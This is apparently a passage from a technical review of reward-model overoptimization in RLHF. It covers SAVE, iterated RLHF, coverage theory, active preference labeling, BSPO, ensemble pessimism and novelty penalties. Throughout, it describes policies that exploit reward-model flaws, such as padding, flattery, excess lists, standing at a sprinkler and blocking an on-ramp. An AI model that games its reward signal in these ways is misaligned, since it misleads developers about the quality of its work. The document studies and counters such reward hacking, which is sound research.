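The published method closest to self-training for reward models is SAVE, from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It updates the reward model throughout policy training without new labels from people or another model.

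SAVE adds a second output, called the anchor, to the reward model. The anchor predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. At each step, the policy writes several responses and the reward model scores them. SAVE counts a response as good if its score is above the anchor and bad if it is below. Suppose the anchor is 2 and three responses score 4, 2.1 and 0. Early in training, SAVE would typically ignore the response that scored 2.1 because it is too close to the anchor. It would train the reward model to keep the first response above the anchor and the third below it, then update the anchor and train the policy with the new scores.

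Wang and colleagues started from a reward model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for two policies, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | With Qwen2.5-3B | With Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on ordinary preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring response labeled better than the lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
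| Average score of the group used as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gain over more ordinary training is 0.3 points with one policy and 0.9 with the other. These gains are small, given that SAVE's average with Qwen3-4B ranged from 76.5 to 77.3 when only the reinforcement learning algorithm changed. The comparison with a frozen policy is meant to show that the reward model benefits from fresh responses, but most of the 0.8-point difference comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. On the other five, the average difference is 0.3 points.

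Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest brought no overall benefit. The researchers explain that this method pushes the scores of two responses apart even if they are equally good, so the reward model learns from superficial differences. Using the group's average as the anchor was far worse, perhaps for a related reason. Some responses in a group nearly always score below its average, even when all of them are good. With a learned anchor, the whole group can fall on one side, and SAVE then skips that prompt.

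The results for trained policies are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues used the improved reward model to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, Qwen3-4B's win rate was 31.9% before this training. Training with the original reward model lowered it to 30.2%, while training with the improved one raised it to 33.9%. GPT-4.1 mini judged the responses on both benchmarks, and the researchers acknowledge that human judgments would be stronger evidence.

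They also argue mathematically that policy training supplies useful examples, because it steers the policy toward responses that the reward model misjudges. This assumes that training exposes such errors, which is plausible, but SAVE takes its labels from the same scores that contain them. If the response that scored 4 in the example was actually the worst of the three, SAVE would count it as good and train the reward model to keep it above the anchor. None of the six benchmarks tests accuracy on the trained policy's own responses, so they can't show whether this happened.

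### Other ways to use unlabeled responses

Four other methods use information other than the reward model's score for a single response. One version of Reward Learning on Policy samples many answers to a prompt from the policy and groups those with similar meanings. It then treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from a smaller group. This uses the policy's consistency as evidence of quality, which makes sense if good answers resemble one another and mistakes vary. After long training against a flawed reward model, however, the largest group may consist of answers that exploit the flaw.

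Mutual-Taught alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After each round of policy training, it labels the updated policy's responses as better than the earlier policy's responses to the same prompts. The new information in these labels is the assumption that training improved the policy. When overoptimization has made the policy worse, the labels are wrong on average, and they train the reward model to prefer the responses it had overrated.

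MetaRM keeps the old human labels and uses the new policy's responses only to change how the reward model learns from those labels. It first adjusts the reward model so that its scores for the new responses spread further apart. It then computes the adjusted model's ordinary loss on the old comparisons and uses that loss to update the original model. This can help when the reward model gives all the new responses nearly the same score, as it might after the policy has learned everything the model rewards. The new responses are unlabeled, so the reward model still learns which responses should score higher from the old labels.

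DIAL trains the reward model on labeled comparisons while making its internal features similar for labeled responses and unlabeled ones from the new setting. This works if the two sets differ in ways that don't affect quality, such as language. But if the new policy has learned to pad its answers, the training also discourages features that detect padding, and the reward model may lose the ability to penalize it. Kozodoi and colleagues tested a related method on their loan data. Its AUC was 0.730, compared with 0.798 for ignoring declined applicants, although they attribute the lower score mainly to the difficulty of compressing 2,409 features.

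All four methods can correct some errors, but none of them has evidence that a particular response is worse than the reward model believes.

### A stronger judge as the credit bureau

A stronger language model can supply such evidence by comparing the new policy's responses, much as a lender might ask a credit bureau about an applicant it declined. Lending experience suggests that the kind of bureau data matters a great deal. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases in which Ash and Meester used records of how declined applicants had repaid other lenders. Estimates of the share of bad leases were much closer to the true share with those records than without them. In the Spanish data, however, labels based on bureau scores gave slightly worse results overall than ignoring the declined applicants.

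A judge model's verdict is closer to a bureau score, which is another model's prediction, than to a repayment record, which is an outcome. The judge's labels help when the judge is more accurate than the reward model on the new policy's responses and makes different mistakes. If both models overrate confident but wrong answers, the labels will reinforce the error. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a judge's labels can't be expected to surpass the judge.

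Developers can check a judge by having people label a small random sample of the new policy's pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time from one that agrees 58% of the time. The sample has to come from the responses the policy is producing now, because a judge that did well on the old policy's pairs may make the same mistakes as the reward model on the new ones.

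## How far does labeling the new policy's outputs solve the problem?

Labeling new comparisons of the current policy's responses removes the mismatch between the responses people labeled and those the reward model has to score, at least until the policy changes again. This takes far fewer labels than importance weighting, which would need hundreds of millions of old pairs at 10 nats per response. In one experiment, labeling 1,000 new pairs per round prevented a collapse in quality beyond 200 nats. But some overoptimization remained, and new labels can't correct the labelers' own errors.

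Developers usually collect the labels in a loop, known as iterated RLHF:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better response in each pair.
3. Developers train a reward model on the new comparisons, often together with older ones.
4. They train a policy against this reward model and return to step 1.

Meta developed its social chat models this way, but the product and prompts changed along with the policy. A simulation with a fixed judge can hold both constant.

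### Four rounds with the same judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop four times. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million in most runs and 160 million in others. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could move hundreds of nats. They ran most methods with eight random seeds.

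In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved beyond about 200 nats, and it ended up below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances for all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

| Training data for the fourth reward model | Comparisons | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1,000 | No collapse |
| Equal samples from all four batches | 1,000 | No collapse, slightly higher scores |
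| All four batches | 4,000 | No collapse, highest scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |

The first row is the most useful for isolating selection. Its method used the same number of comparisons, gold model and starting points for training as round one, but a later policy wrote the responses, so more data can't explain why the collapse disappeared. However, this method had only four runs, and the later pairs may have been more informative for other reasons, such as larger differences in quality.

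Spreading 1,000 comparisons over four policies helped only slightly. Most of the further gain from using all four batches probably came from having four times as many comparisons. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy would have shown how much quantity alone helps, but Wolf and colleagues didn't include one.

The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a gap remained between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. The researchers also compared the full distributions of both scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. The mismatch shrank as the policy approached the responses in the training data, then grew again as it moved further. We would expect this pattern if labels help mostly near the policy that generated the labeled responses.

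Those results come from restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, it didn't recover from overoptimization. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had new labels. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after long training. Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of a good response only if the policy sometimes produces it. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

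### Why old batches still matter

The one-feature example shows what can go wrong when a misspecified reward model learns only from the latest batch. True reward is again t − t²/4, where t is the amount of detail, and the reward model is a straight line in t. Each round, the policy restarts from N(0,1) with β = 0.25, so training it against a line with slope s moves the average detail to s/0.25. Fitting the line to responses with average detail m gives it a slope of 1 − m/2. Labelers report exact differences in reward, and data is unlimited.

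| Round | Average detail, latest batch only | True mean reward | Average detail, all batches | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.25 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −4 | −8.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 12 | −24.25 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −20 | −120.25 | 1.33 | 0.64 |

The first policy writes far too much detail. The second reward model, trained only on that policy's responses, learns that detail is always bad, so the next policy writes far too little, and the swings keep growing. If each reward model is instead trained on all the batches so far, its slope reflects the average over those policies, and training settles at the best amount of detail for this KL penalty. If the penalty's coefficient β were above 0.5, training would also settle with the latest batch alone, because each policy would change less in response to a change in the reward model.

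Wolf and colleagues point out that known convergence proofs for repeated retraining require small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the responses, a condition that reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet. But their runs with the latest batch didn't swing like this, which suggests that their reward models were much less misspecified than a straight line.

### What coverage theory predicts

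Coverage measures how well the old policy's responses represent those of another policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to compare DPO, which trains only on a fixed set of pairs, with reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The paper calls the second method online because the new policy generates responses during training, although nobody labels them.

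Suppose the old policy writes responses a and b half the time each and never writes c, and people like a and b equally. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of a and b have changed relative to each other. If both fall from 50% to 30%, the loss stays the same, and c now makes up 40% of the output. No pair in the dataset includes c, so the problem can't be detected from the data. Reinforcement learning samples from the new policy, so its samples would include c, and the KL penalty on c would be infinite.

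Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail completely unless the old policy covers every response that any policy might produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs coverage only for policies within a certain distance of the old one. If scores lie between −R and R, that distance is 2R/β nats. In both cases, the bound on the loss of quality is proportional to

C · √ε,

where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the old policy's responses, and C is the largest factor by which an allowed policy can raise a response's probability.

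They also tested a version of DPO that adds a KL penalty measured on the new policy's own unlabeled responses. On the summarization task, it reduced the divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 69 to 49 nats and raised its win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Unlabeled responses can therefore help limit drift, but the guarantee for old labels is still weak. With scores between −2 and 2 and β at 0.1, the allowed distance is 40 nats, and a policy that far away can make a response more than 10¹⁷ times as probable.

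New labels help because coverage can improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of DPO that labels a new batch from the current policy in every round. The paper measures coverage by how much response features vary. If a feature varies 100 times as much under the best policy as under the current one, the current policy's pairs contain relatively little information about it. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch is more informative.

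Let C now be the worst such ratio at the start, R the largest possible distance to the best policy's parameters, and ε the error that developers will accept in those parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the main result is:

- With all pairs from the old policy, the worst case requires at least C/ε² comparisons.
- With new pairs in each round, the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε) is enough.

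For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, fixed data requires 100 million comparisons, while new labels require 250,000. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons when the data is fixed, but with new labels it mainly determines how large each batch must be for training to make progress. Both approaches still need roughly C comparisons to learn anything useful, so new labels don't make it easier to get started if the old policy almost never writes good responses. The proof also assumes that the policy can represent the best solution and that the labels follow the true preferences.

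Their experiments agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because training with new labels each round used about three times as many labels as training on a fixed set. On a chat task, three rounds of new labels gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.3% for three passes over the fixed set.

### The same number of labels

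*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods at equal numbers of labels. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind and simulated human choices with a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first method took all its pairs from the original policy. The second retrained both the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 labels, and the third updated both after every 64. The fourth did the same as the third but also chose which pairs to label.

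All three methods that used newer responses did much better than the first. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth reached the same win rate that the first reached with 200,000. This is stronger evidence for fresh labels than the experiments by Kim and colleagues, because the improvement can't be due to more data. But choosing pairs and other differences in design also contributed to the tenfold reduction in labels.

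Asghari and colleagues project that their method will do as well with a million labels as the first method would with a billion. This projection is very uncertain because they extended the first method's curve to a billion labels from only 200,000. The simulator also judged the final policies, so the experiment can't show how real people's mistakes would affect the results.

Frequent labeling didn't prevent every kind of collapse. Performance in the continuously updated version eventually fell sharply, even though the reward model kept receiving labels for current responses. The team fixed this by adding a small positive number to each training signal. For example, adding 0.05 would change signals of 0.3 for a preferred response and −0.3 for a rejected one to 0.35 and −0.25. The fix didn't change the kind of data used to train the reward model, so this collapse probably had more to do with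 how the policy learned from the scores than with old labels.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active learning tries to pick the most informative pairs for people to label. The calculation is simplest when only the reward model's last layer is trainable, the case that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies. The uncertainty about a pair is then

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where z is the difference between the two responses' features, and the matrix H adds up the information from earlier comparisons.

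Suppose 100 labeled pairs differ by one unit in detail and only four differ by one unit in tone. If each choice was close to a coin toss, each pair adds a quarter to the matching entry of H, giving 25 for detail and 1 for tone. The standard errors are 0.2 and 1, so the next label should go to a pair that differs in tone. This rule directs labels to features that rarely varied in the old data, but only if the reward model already represents them.

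Asghari and colleagues estimated uncertainty with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and of the 120 possible pairs, the team labeled the one whose predicted outcome varied most among the networks. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Selecting only for predictions near 50% might have led to the least informative pair, although a label for it would be mostly noise.

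Other researchers found little benefit from active selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they used DPO to train policies of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of responses from the current policy. Choosing the pairs actively gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

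The selection rule may also have been a poor one. It chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The model already predicts the outcomes of those pairs most confidently, so a label often adds little unless the prediction is wrong. The rule did make training more stable for one small model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, random selection lowered that model's average score on standard benchmarks by 12.4 points, with large differences between runs, while the rule lowered it by 0.4.

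### How active selection adds its own bias

Active learning also produces a selected sample, because it chooses which comparisons to label based on the model's uncertainty. If the rule uses only the text and the model's predictions, this is selection on observables. But importance weights can't correct for a rule that always takes the most uncertain pair, just as they can't correct for a lender's strict cut-off. A misspecified reward model will then fit the uncertain pairs best and fit less well the pairs the policy produces most often.

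Confident errors are a more serious problem. As in Howe's simulation, all the networks can agree on the same wrong answer, and the rule then selects other pairs for labeling. Suppose 10% of the new policy's pairs contain such an error. A random sample of 200 pairs would include about 20 of them, while a sample chosen by disagreement might include none. Developers could reduce this risk by labeling some randomly chosen pairs. They would need random pairs to measure accuracy anyway, since testing only on the most uncertain pairs would make the reward model look less accurate than it is.

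Selection can leave errors in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from a small simulated world, where an agent should water tomatoes. A faulty reward function also gives it points for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. One method for repairing the reward function requested labels for the most uncertain pairs among its own policy's attempts. The policy headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way, so it learned from the labels to value those tomatoes. It never visited the other half of the world, so no comparison covered that half.

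### Repairing a faulty reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a more targeted method, which starts with a handwritten reward function and learns a correction from comparisons. In a traffic simulation, for example, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles. A policy trained on that reward blocked the on-ramp, which let cars already on the highway go faster.

In each round, one method trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares its behavior with that of a separate reference policy. If the reward function ranks a pair of behaviors wrongly, it may have overrated the less preferred behavior or underrated the preferred one. The method mostly lowers the reward of the less preferred behavior, because policy training tends to find behavior that the reward function overrates.

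Labeling the new policy's outputs can be very efficient if the reward function is wrong in only one place. Suppose there are 100 possible actions, and the reward function ranks a bad action first and the best action second. The new policy chooses the bad action, and the reference policy chooses a better one. A single comparison between these two can push the bad action down the ranking, and the next policy will then choose the best action. With randomly chosen pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average just to include the bad action.

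The actual experiments used many more labels, with 361 simulated comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in a diabetes treatment task and 6,241 in a pandemic policy task. In all four tasks, the method matched or outperformed every alternative the researchers tested. But in the diabetes task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

None of these tasks involved a language model, but comparing the new policy with a reference could also help in RLHF. If the new policy ends every answer with flattery, comparing two of its answers to the same prompt won't show whether people like the flattery, but comparing one of them with an answer from the old policy could. Wolf and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the same policy, even when they combined several batches, so their results don't show how much mixed pairs would help. Mixed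 pairs can't entirely replace pairs from the new policy alone, because once the new policy reliably beats the old one, they provide little information about how to improve it further.

### What new labels cost and what they leave uncorrected

If each comparison takes three minutes, labelers need 50 hours for 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 hours for 20,000. Updating after every 64 labels would also mean stopping to wait for labelers more than 300 times before reaching 20,000. Larger rounds mean fewer delays but let the policy move further from the labeled responses. The analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters most.

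A judge model could label responses much faster than people but would pass its own mistakes on to the policy. Oh and colleagues saw this when they used DeBERTa, a fairly weak language model, as the judge. DeBERTa labeled the current policy's responses throughout training, so its labels were never out of date. It often preferred the trained policy's responses to the original policy's more than 90% of the time, while the policy's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Consistent mistakes by human labelers would cause the same kind of problem, and with more frequent labeling the policy would only learn those mistakes more accurately.

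## Can training avoid outputs the reward model has not seen?

Developers can leave the reward model unchanged and keep the new policy near the responses that people labeled. A cautious bank similarly refuses to lend to groups whose repayment it has never observed. This strategy requires no new labels and no estimate of how good the unfamiliar responses are. In some experiments, true quality kept rising with this strategy where it fell under ordinary training. But the strategy can't correct the reward model's errors on familiar responses, and it gives up any better responses outside the data.

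### What the KL penalty measures

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit how far a policy moves in training, but it measures distance from the starting policy. This matches the distance from the labeled data only if the starting policy wrote the labeled responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the responses generally came from elsewhere, and that in that case the penalty doesn't address the reward model's distribution shift.

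Suppose the starting policy uses bullet points in 1% of its answers and rhyme in another 1%. The reward model was trained on labeled responses from several other models, including thousands with bullet points but none in rhyme. A policy that switches entirely to either style has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the starting policy. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty is therefore 0.46 points for both styles, even though only bullet points appeared in the reward model's training data.

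A penalty strong enough to keep the policy from rhyming will also discourage it from using bullet points. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy against a single reward model and needed a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which substantially lowered the final gold score. The penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare.

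### Penalizing tokens that the labeled data doesn't support

Dai and colleagues designed behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) to measure familiarity from the labeled data itself. It works as follows:

1. Train the reward model to recognize unsupported tokens as well as to score responses, as described earlier.
2. Have the policy write responses, score them, and mark the unsupported tokens (those with a probability below one in 10,000).
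3. Train PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward a partial response will earn. After a supported token, use the normal training target. After an unsupported one, set the target to −15, which is below any score the reward model gives.
4. Update the policy with PPO, which makes tokens with better predicted outcomes more likely, then return to step 2.

Suppose a partial response could continue with token A, B or C, and their predicted rewards are 2, 3 and 9. The 9 is too high because the reward model overrates what follows C. Ordinary PPO would favor C. If C is unsupported, BSPO replaces the 9 with −15, and the policy learns to favor B. BSPO leaves the values of A and B unchanged, whereas a KL penalty would adjust those too. The published algorithm also includes a KL penalty.

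Dai and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of the method, the policy keeps improving until it scores highest under the reward model among policies that use only supported tokens. The reward model can still be wrong about supported responses, so the theorem doesn't rule out overoptimization among them.

The test for support also checks one token at a time. If every token in a 300-token response has a probability of one in 1,000 under the labeled data, the whole response passes, even though its probability is 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. A policy could combine tokens that each pass the test into a response unlike any that people labeled.

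### Did true quality still fall?

In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, two ensemble methods, and a version of PPO that holds the reward model's score near a chosen limit. They used reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the other methods overoptimized, but with BSPO the gold score rose throughout training at every reward model size and ended higher than with any other method.

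The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO but rose sharply when the older methods overoptimized. BSPO also kept improving the gold score at KL divergences where policies trained with only a KL penalty had begun to get worse. It avoided overoptimization even when 15% of the labels were wrong.

These results, together with the reward model's much lower accuracy on unsupported responses, suggest that such responses caused much of the decline. But BSPO's responses also stayed moderate in length, unlike those of ordinary PPO, so a simple length limit might have achieved part of the gain. The comparison with the KL penalty can't show how much the choice of reference matters, because the two methods also penalize tokens differently. A useful control would apply BSPO's token rule with the starting policy's probabilities instead of the labeled data's.

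Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o judge the policies. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy to the starting one.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
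| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO declined by only four points, but BSPO finished almost 15 points ahead of it. BSPO was still improving when training stopped, so the experiment can't show whether it would eventually have overoptimized.

Developers have to choose the threshold for support without knowing true quality. Thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a million all worked well. Progress was slower at one in 1,000, perhaps because the rule excluded tokens that the reward model could score accurately. It was also slower at one in 10 million, perhaps because the rule allowed too many unfamiliar tokens.

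### Pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to give a response a lower score when the reward model is uncertain about it. This is known as pessimism, and developers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same response. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean of all the scores;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

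The following example uses five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar | −0.5, 0.2, 1.8, 2.5, 3.0 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The unfamiliar response scores higher under the mean, while the familiar one scores higher under both pessimistic rules. Unlike BSPO, this approach doesn't need a separate model of the labeled data, because it uses disagreement among the reward models as a sign that a response is unfamiliar.

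Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, then used five reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Averaging the models' scores led to overoptimization, but neither pessimistic rule did. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality.

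More recent work has changed how the pessimistic score is calculated. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over rewards, which is then converted into a single effective reward for training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains each member of an ensemble on a different subset of the comparisons and uses the lowest reward implied by any member. Training on different subsets should make the models disagree more, but if the old policy wrote every response in the dataset, all the subsets will be missing the same kinds of responses.

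### Errors that every model shares

The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles came from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, differing only in their random seeds. To test whether this made them too similar, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

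Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, a bigger model rated the chosen summary above the original policy's 90% of the time for these ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, the policy wrote short summaries with fewer numbers, omitting details it could have gotten wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change, so neither using the lowest score nor penalizing variance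 would have stopped it.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but disagree too little about responses far from the training data. For example, if longer summaries were preferred slightly more often in the training data, every model can learn to reward length and keep rewarding it in summaries longer than any in that data.

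The one-feature example, in which a linear reward model overrates high levels of detail t, shows how large a shared error can be. Suppose a developer trains five such models, each on a separate sample of 100,000 of the old policy's pairs. Their slopes would all be close to 0.9, with typical differences of about 0.01. A response with t = 4 and one with t = 0 are equally good, but the models would rate the first about 3.6 points higher. The standard deviation of their scores would be only about 0.03, so pessimism would subtract a few hundredths of a point and leave almost all of the error.

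*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a shared error can't be detected from an ensemble's scores alone. If three models all give a response a score of 5, its true quality may be 5, or it may be 2 with every model overrating it by 3 points. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human label, or an assumption about the errors.

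They also calculated how much a shared error reduces the value of adding models. If the errors of J equally accurate models have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent models. In one test, four models from three families were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true correlation may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured quality with another learned model. As they show, that model's own mistakes look like an error shared by all the others.

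In another of their experiments, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer to 12 problems. Two pessimistic rules, one using the lowest of the five scores and the other a penalty for uncertainty, each gave 13. The best single model gave 9, and a perfect judge would have given 44. With so few correct answers, the test couldn't detect a small advantage for pessimism, but every rule missed at least 31 problems for which a correct answer was available.

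Wider uncertainty intervals don't solve the problem either. Developers could widen an ensemble's intervals until they contained 90% of the true rewards for the old policy's responses, but this wouldn't ensure the same coverage for the new policy's responses. As in Howe's simulation, coverage could be much lower where labels are rare. Subtracting the same amount from every score also doesn't change the ranking, so the policy learns the same behavior as before.

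### Measuring novelty instead of disagreement

A direct measure of novelty can flag an unfamiliar response even when every reward model gives it the same score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features for ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. A larger network reproduced the features more accurately but worked less well. They attribute this to the larger network reproducing unfamiliar features too well.

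They used this penalty in best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing among 512 responses. GSM8K contains school math problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard covers varied reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems.

| Choice based on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
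|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Novelty penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

Combining the reward model with the novelty penalty beat the reward model alone on all three tasks. But compared with the penalty alone, adding the reward model improved results by only 0.8 points on GSM8K and made them worse on the other two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers, which may be a good strategy mainly when each problem has one correct answer. The penalty also favored answers in the required format. In one example, the reward model's top choice was a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the penalized score favored a short, correct answer that did.

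This method shares a weakness with the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues trained the small network on the policy's own responses as a substitute for the reward model's training data. A response typical of the policy will therefore count as familiar even if the reward model was never trained on anything like it.

### The price of staying close

All these methods can exclude good responses along with bad ones. Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of responses close to the old policy, because they also block better responses that lie slightly outside the data. BSPO makes no exception for an unsupported token that leads to an excellent answer.

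It is also hard to know where to set the limit. In the one-feature example, a policy trained against the linear reward model will add as much detail as the rules allow. The true reward at the limit is then:

| Highest t allowed | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 |

With 100,000 labeled pairs, about six responses would have t above 4. A rule that excludes only responses unlike any in the data would therefore set the limit on t at 4 or higher, where the extra detail has lost all its value. A limit of 1 is safer but gives up a quarter of the possible reward. If the true reward were equal to t, the reward model would be right at every level of detail, and any limit would exclude better responses. Developers can't determine which case they are in from how often the old policy wrote each kind of response.

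DPO is stricter still, because it learns only from the labeled pairs. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, it beat the overoptimized PPO policy 62% of the time but beat BSPO only 26%. They attribute BSPO's advantage to its ability to explore new responses within the region the labeled data supports.

If developers collect their next comparisons from a policy trained to avoid unfamiliar responses, they will learn little about those responses from the new labels. They could instead collect them from a less restricted policy and apply the penalty for unfamiliar responses only when training the policy that people will use. Responses that the reward model overrates do little harm if only labelers see them and can mark them down.

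Unfamiliar prompts are a harder problem because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the labeled data may not support any response to them. Avoiding unsupported responses then gives the policy no guidance, but the model still has to write something. It could fall back on the old policy's answer, which is no better than it was before training but hasn't been optimized against the reward model's mistakes.

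## How much of overoptimization does the selection explain?

Selection is responsible for the loss of true quality that developers would have avoided by training the same kind of reward model on pairs written by the new policy, with the same labelers comparing the same number of pairs. In experiments with a gold reward model, selection probably accounts for most of the decline in true quality. When people supply the labels, its share is smaller and much less certain.

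Four other causes can separate a reward model's score from true quality:

- random errors in the scores of familiar responses, which training exploits by favoring the overrated ones;
- limited capacity, when the reward model can't represent the true reward even where it has plenty of labels;
- heavy-tailed errors, when a few responses get enormous scores by mistake;
- wrong labels, when the labelers themselves prefer the worse response.

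### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score as a policy moved away from its starting point. They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting score to zero:

best-of-n: true score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a true score of 1.25 at 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats.

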